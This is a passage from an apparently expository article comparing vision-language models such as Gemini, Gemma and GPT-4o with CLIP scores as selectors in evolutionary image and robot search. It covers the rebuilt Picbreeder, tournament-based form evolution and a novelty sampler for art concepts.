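| Gemini, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Gemini, memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
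| Gemini, 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| Gemini, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The default agent's semantic recall is about three-quarters of the way from chance to the human level, so Gemini can breed recognisable objects. But its archives are no more visually varied than uncurated ones. Their visual coverage is 0.614, against 0.612 for chance and 0.681 for people, and the difference from chance is well within the margin of error. The default archives contained dozens of minor variations on a few forms, especially foxes and fishbones.

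The family trees suggest the cause. Gemini kept branching from the same images and rarely started afresh. Its lineages also moved in shorter steps than human ones. One human line of published images went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The most similar Gemini line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and a car. The team picked this pair by hand, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't measure it.

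The human figures come from a single archive, so there is no margin of error for them. Picbreeder's makers, rather than ordinary visitors, contributed 827 of the first 7,500 or so images to seed the site.

### Memory and chance

Without any memory, the agents often published duplicates, and every measure except tree balance fell. Remembering one earlier step prevented the worst of this, probably because the model could notice that it had just made the same choice. Longer memories did not improve on that. With ten earlier steps, semantic recall dropped to 0.079, slightly below chance, and several runs filled up with almost photographic views of soda cans from above. The team suspects that an agent that rereads its own reasons sticks more closely to its first idea. Memory of the whole session brought variety back to about the default level, but this setting also added a prompt forbidding redundant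 images, so the memory may not have contributed.

Replacing a quarter of the model's selections with random ones raised both coverage scores and left recall about the same. With more random selections than that, the images became less legible. Even when every selection within a session was random, and Gemini decided only what to branch and how to rate it, recall stayed slightly above chance. The trees remained lopsided in all these settings because the model still clearly favoured one entry, even when the archive was varied.

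### A thousand personalities

Ten copies of one model may not differ in taste as people do, so the team had Gemini 3 Pro write up to 1,000 short character descriptions, such as a preference for images that evoke the smell of campfire smoke, and gave each session one at random. With ten personalities, visual coverage fell slightly because each agent kept returning to its own part of the archive. One agent, whose description mentioned the red of terracotta clay, published a long series of nearly identical reddish squares. With 1,000 personalities, an agent seldom found an image that matched its own taste and had to start from one that reflected another agent's.

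This setting matched people on semantic coverage, scoring 0.734 against their 0.730, with a standard error of 0.013. But 10 to 20 per cent of its archive consisted of dense, mostly grey patterns in which the team could not make out anything. Those 200 to 400 images, out of 2,000, are more than enough to supply all 100 representatives used to calculate a coverage score.

Earle and colleagues compare the patterns to adversarial attacks, like the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved with the same kind of network. They suggest that several agents may have shaped one pattern until each could find its own preference in it. Some of the patterns may have a simpler explanation. Three of the 40 personalities printed in the paper call for images like bad television reception, faulty videotape or video feedback, so an agent with one of those personalities would be following its instructions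 if it published static. Counting how many of the patterns came from those agents would separate the two explanations.

A model that answers in words can, like a similarity score, favour patterns that mean nothing to people. Making the model name what it sees and give a reason does not prevent this if the model can find a subject in anything. Weaker models were more prone to the problem. Archives from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite tended towards fine-grained noise, and those from two versions of Qwen3-VL collapsed into it completely.

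The measures had the same weakness. Gemini wrote the captions used to measure semantic coverage, so if it gives a different subject for each pattern, the captions will be far apart and the score will be high. Visual coverage, which uses no captions, also rose to 0.665. The team collected no human ratings, so the claim that these patterns make the archive worse is its own judgment. Still, it is hard to imagine visitors to Picbreeder rating several hundred uninterpretable grey images as highly as the faces and animals that the original users published. The team proposes having a model caption the same pattern many times. If the captions kept changing, the variety would come from the captioning rather than the picture.

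### Other models, and the inside of a skull

The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored below 2.5 Pro on semantic recall and tended to fixate on one form, often a mushroom. The selecting model's quirks thus shape the archive much as a human enthusiast's would, but they affect every session. Money limits the number of such comparisons, since an archive of 10,000 images with full memory costs about $10,000. The team had spent around $150,000 on Gemini in total.

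One finding favors choosing over matching. Kumar, Clune and their co-authors had trained a network by gradient descent to reproduce the Picbreeder skull exactly, then changed connections one at a time in both the original network and the copy. Changing a single connection in the original could open the mouth or close an eye, while changes in the copy distorted the picture without producing meaningful variations. Earle and colleagues repeated the test on a skull from one of their automated runs. The changes were fairly smooth and mostly still gave skulls, although no connection controlled a mouth or an eye. This is only a hint, because it comes from one rougher skull and the algorithm that produced it also differs from gradient descent in other ways.

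### Choosing between two

Other projects ask the model to compare only two candidates. *Evolution & Foundation* (Banarse, Todd and colleagues, 2026) evolves three-dimensional forms using a system that the artist William Latham and the mathematician Stephen Todd began in the 1980s. The team first showed Gemini up to 12 images at once and asked for the best. It favoured the earliest images and seemed to overlook some of the later ones, and the team found no arrangement of the prompt that removed this bias for more than two images. The choice of format therefore matters, but these tests used Gemini 1.5, so they do not show that the later Gemini had the same trouble with Picbreeder's 15 images.

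Asking the model to score images also worked badly. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, one call gave scores up to 500, while an identical call gave almost every image a 0. By contrast, CLIP always gives the same score for the same image and text.

In each generation of the final system, Gemini compares 16 forms in eight pairs and gives written reasons for each choice. The winners survive, and each produces one mutated copy. Over 200 generations, Gemini makes 1,600 comparisons. The prompt asks which form looks more like the target "or shows promise to evolve into" it, and states how many generations remain. In principle, this addresses Woolley and Stanley's objection, because Gemini can keep a shapeless body that might evolve into a chicken, while a CLIP score measures only current likeness.

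The runs produced abstract but recognisable chickens and fly heads, but a chameleon proved very hard. Searches for a diatom, a microscopic alga with a glassy shell, often got stuck on sea urchins, which had the right symmetry but the wrong surface. Others settled on tight spirals like ammonites, which the drawing system produces easily and Gemini kept preferring. Looking ahead evidently did not eliminate dead ends. Banarse and colleagues contrast their method with CLIP scoring but did not run the same search with CLIP. A run costs about 24 dollars, including 16 for Gemini, which is roughly a cent per comparison. At that price, the 100,000 tournaments of Fernando and colleagues would cost about 1,000 dollars.

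Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, gave people and a model the same task. They evolved simulated soft robots made of up to 49 blocks, some of which expand and contract. The program showed Gemma 3 four snapshots of each of two robots, and the model chose the one that moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". The program ran each comparison twice, swapping the robots' positions the second time, and accepted a choice only if it stayed the same. Nine students then judged the same starting pairs.

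| Word | Agreement between Gemma and the students |
|---|---|
| adorably | 43% |
| weirdly | 62% |
| solemnly | 56% |

Choosing at random would give 50 per cent. Each figure is based on 90 pairs, so its margin of error is about 10 points, and only the result for "weirdly" is clearly different from chance. The students also worked in Japanese, in which the words may have slightly different meanings.

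The populations nevertheless evolved in similar directions over 20 generations. Under "weirdly", both kinds of selection produced bodies that spread wide open, and under "solemnly", almost square ones that barely moved. This is probably because small, steady preferences add up over generations while one-off disagreements cancel out. But preferences that people do not share also add up. Gemma's solemn robots often had hollow interiors, whereas the students preferred solid ones. A selector's agreement with people on single pairs may therefore not show whether it will take a population roughly where they would or introduce a feature that nobody wanted.

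### Novelty as advice

The *Cultural Alien Sampler* leaves the choice of ideas to two small language models and uses embeddings mainly to keep watch. Artiles, Yakura and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alien Sampler*, treat a picture as a combination of concepts, such as "landscape", "geometry" and "bioluminescence". One GPT-2 model learned which concepts occur together in single artworks, and the other learned which occur across one artist's work as a whole. The sampler looks for combinations that would make a coherent picture but that few artists would have thought of. It draws $N = 256$ candidates from the first model, ranks them by how likely each model finds them, and picks the one with the highest

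$$S = (1-\beta)\,(N - R_{\text{coherence}}) - \beta\,(N - R_{\text{context}}),$$

where rank 1 is the most likely and $\beta = 0.85$. With this weight, rarity counts for far more than coherence. A combination ranked 200th for coherence and 250th for familiarity scores 3.3, and one ranked 10th and 200th scores −10.7. Coherence still matters, because the first model proposed all the candidates.

GPT-4o then turns the concepts into a prompt, and an image generator draws a picture from it. The program applies ASAL's novelty formula to both the prompt and the picture, using CLIP for the picture, and averages the two results. It has no rule for keeping the highest-scoring picture, but it drops concepts that repeatedly fail to improve on their best novelty score and shows recent scores to GPT-4o as guidance. Artiles and colleagues therefore say that novelty is not a strict objective, although they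 instruct GPT-4o to treat maximising the novelty score as its primary goal.

Unlike Earle and colleagues, this team used human evaluators. Fifty compared pictures for originality and another fifty for harmony, in 5,000 pairs each. The sampler, 16 art students and GPT-4o all beat random concepts on originality, with no significant differences among the three. On harmony, the sampler and the students did equally well, and both beat GPT-4o. But the gaps were small. If the reported skill scores follow the usual logistic scale, the sampler's pictures would beat GPT-4o's on originality in about 51 per cent of pairs.

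GPT-4o's weakness was clearer over many runs. Of the concepts it proposed, 59 per cent had also appeared in its other runs, and 74 per cent when its suggestions were unrestricted. The students and the sampler repeated themselves far less. GPT-4o kept returning to the same concepts, as Gemini did with foxes and mushrooms, even though it was told explicitly to be novel and was shown its scores.

### Judges and CLIP scores on the same search

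The most direct comparison so far is Krol and McCormack's, in which the two methods did about equally well, but it covers only one artist and one style of line drawing. *PromptEvolver* ran its search for prompts under several similarity scores, and each version did best on the score it had optimised. This is a reason not to evaluate a search with the same model that guided it, whether that model is CLIP or a generative judge. *PromptEvolver* did not test a generative judge as the score.

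Elsewhere the two kinds of scorer often disagree. *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.29 between ordinary CLIP models and four large generative judges. If the scores follow bell curves, they agree on about 56 to 60 per cent of pairs. After training on a judge's preferences, the CLIP models reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.84 with it. A search could then approximate the judge's preferences with about as much compute as CLIP needs, though it would again have a fixed score to exploit.

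Low agreement does not show which scorer is closer to people's judgements. For generated images, *ImagenWorld* (2026) finds that a generative judge ranks pairs as people do 74 to 79 per cent of the time, and does best on whether an image fits its prompt. It penalises unreadable text and other visual flaws too little, so a long search would let them through. Interest is harder to measure than fit. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) compared GPT-4o with people and found that both rated flowers, birds and nature scenes as interesting, but only GPT-4o rated some other groups of images that way.

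The rebuilt Picbreeder would allow a fairer comparison than any of these. A program could choose in place of Gemini at each step, picking the image that SigLIP 2 places closest to any of the nouns, or furthest from the archive, with everything else unchanged. People could then say which archive they would rather browse, without knowing which selector had produced it.
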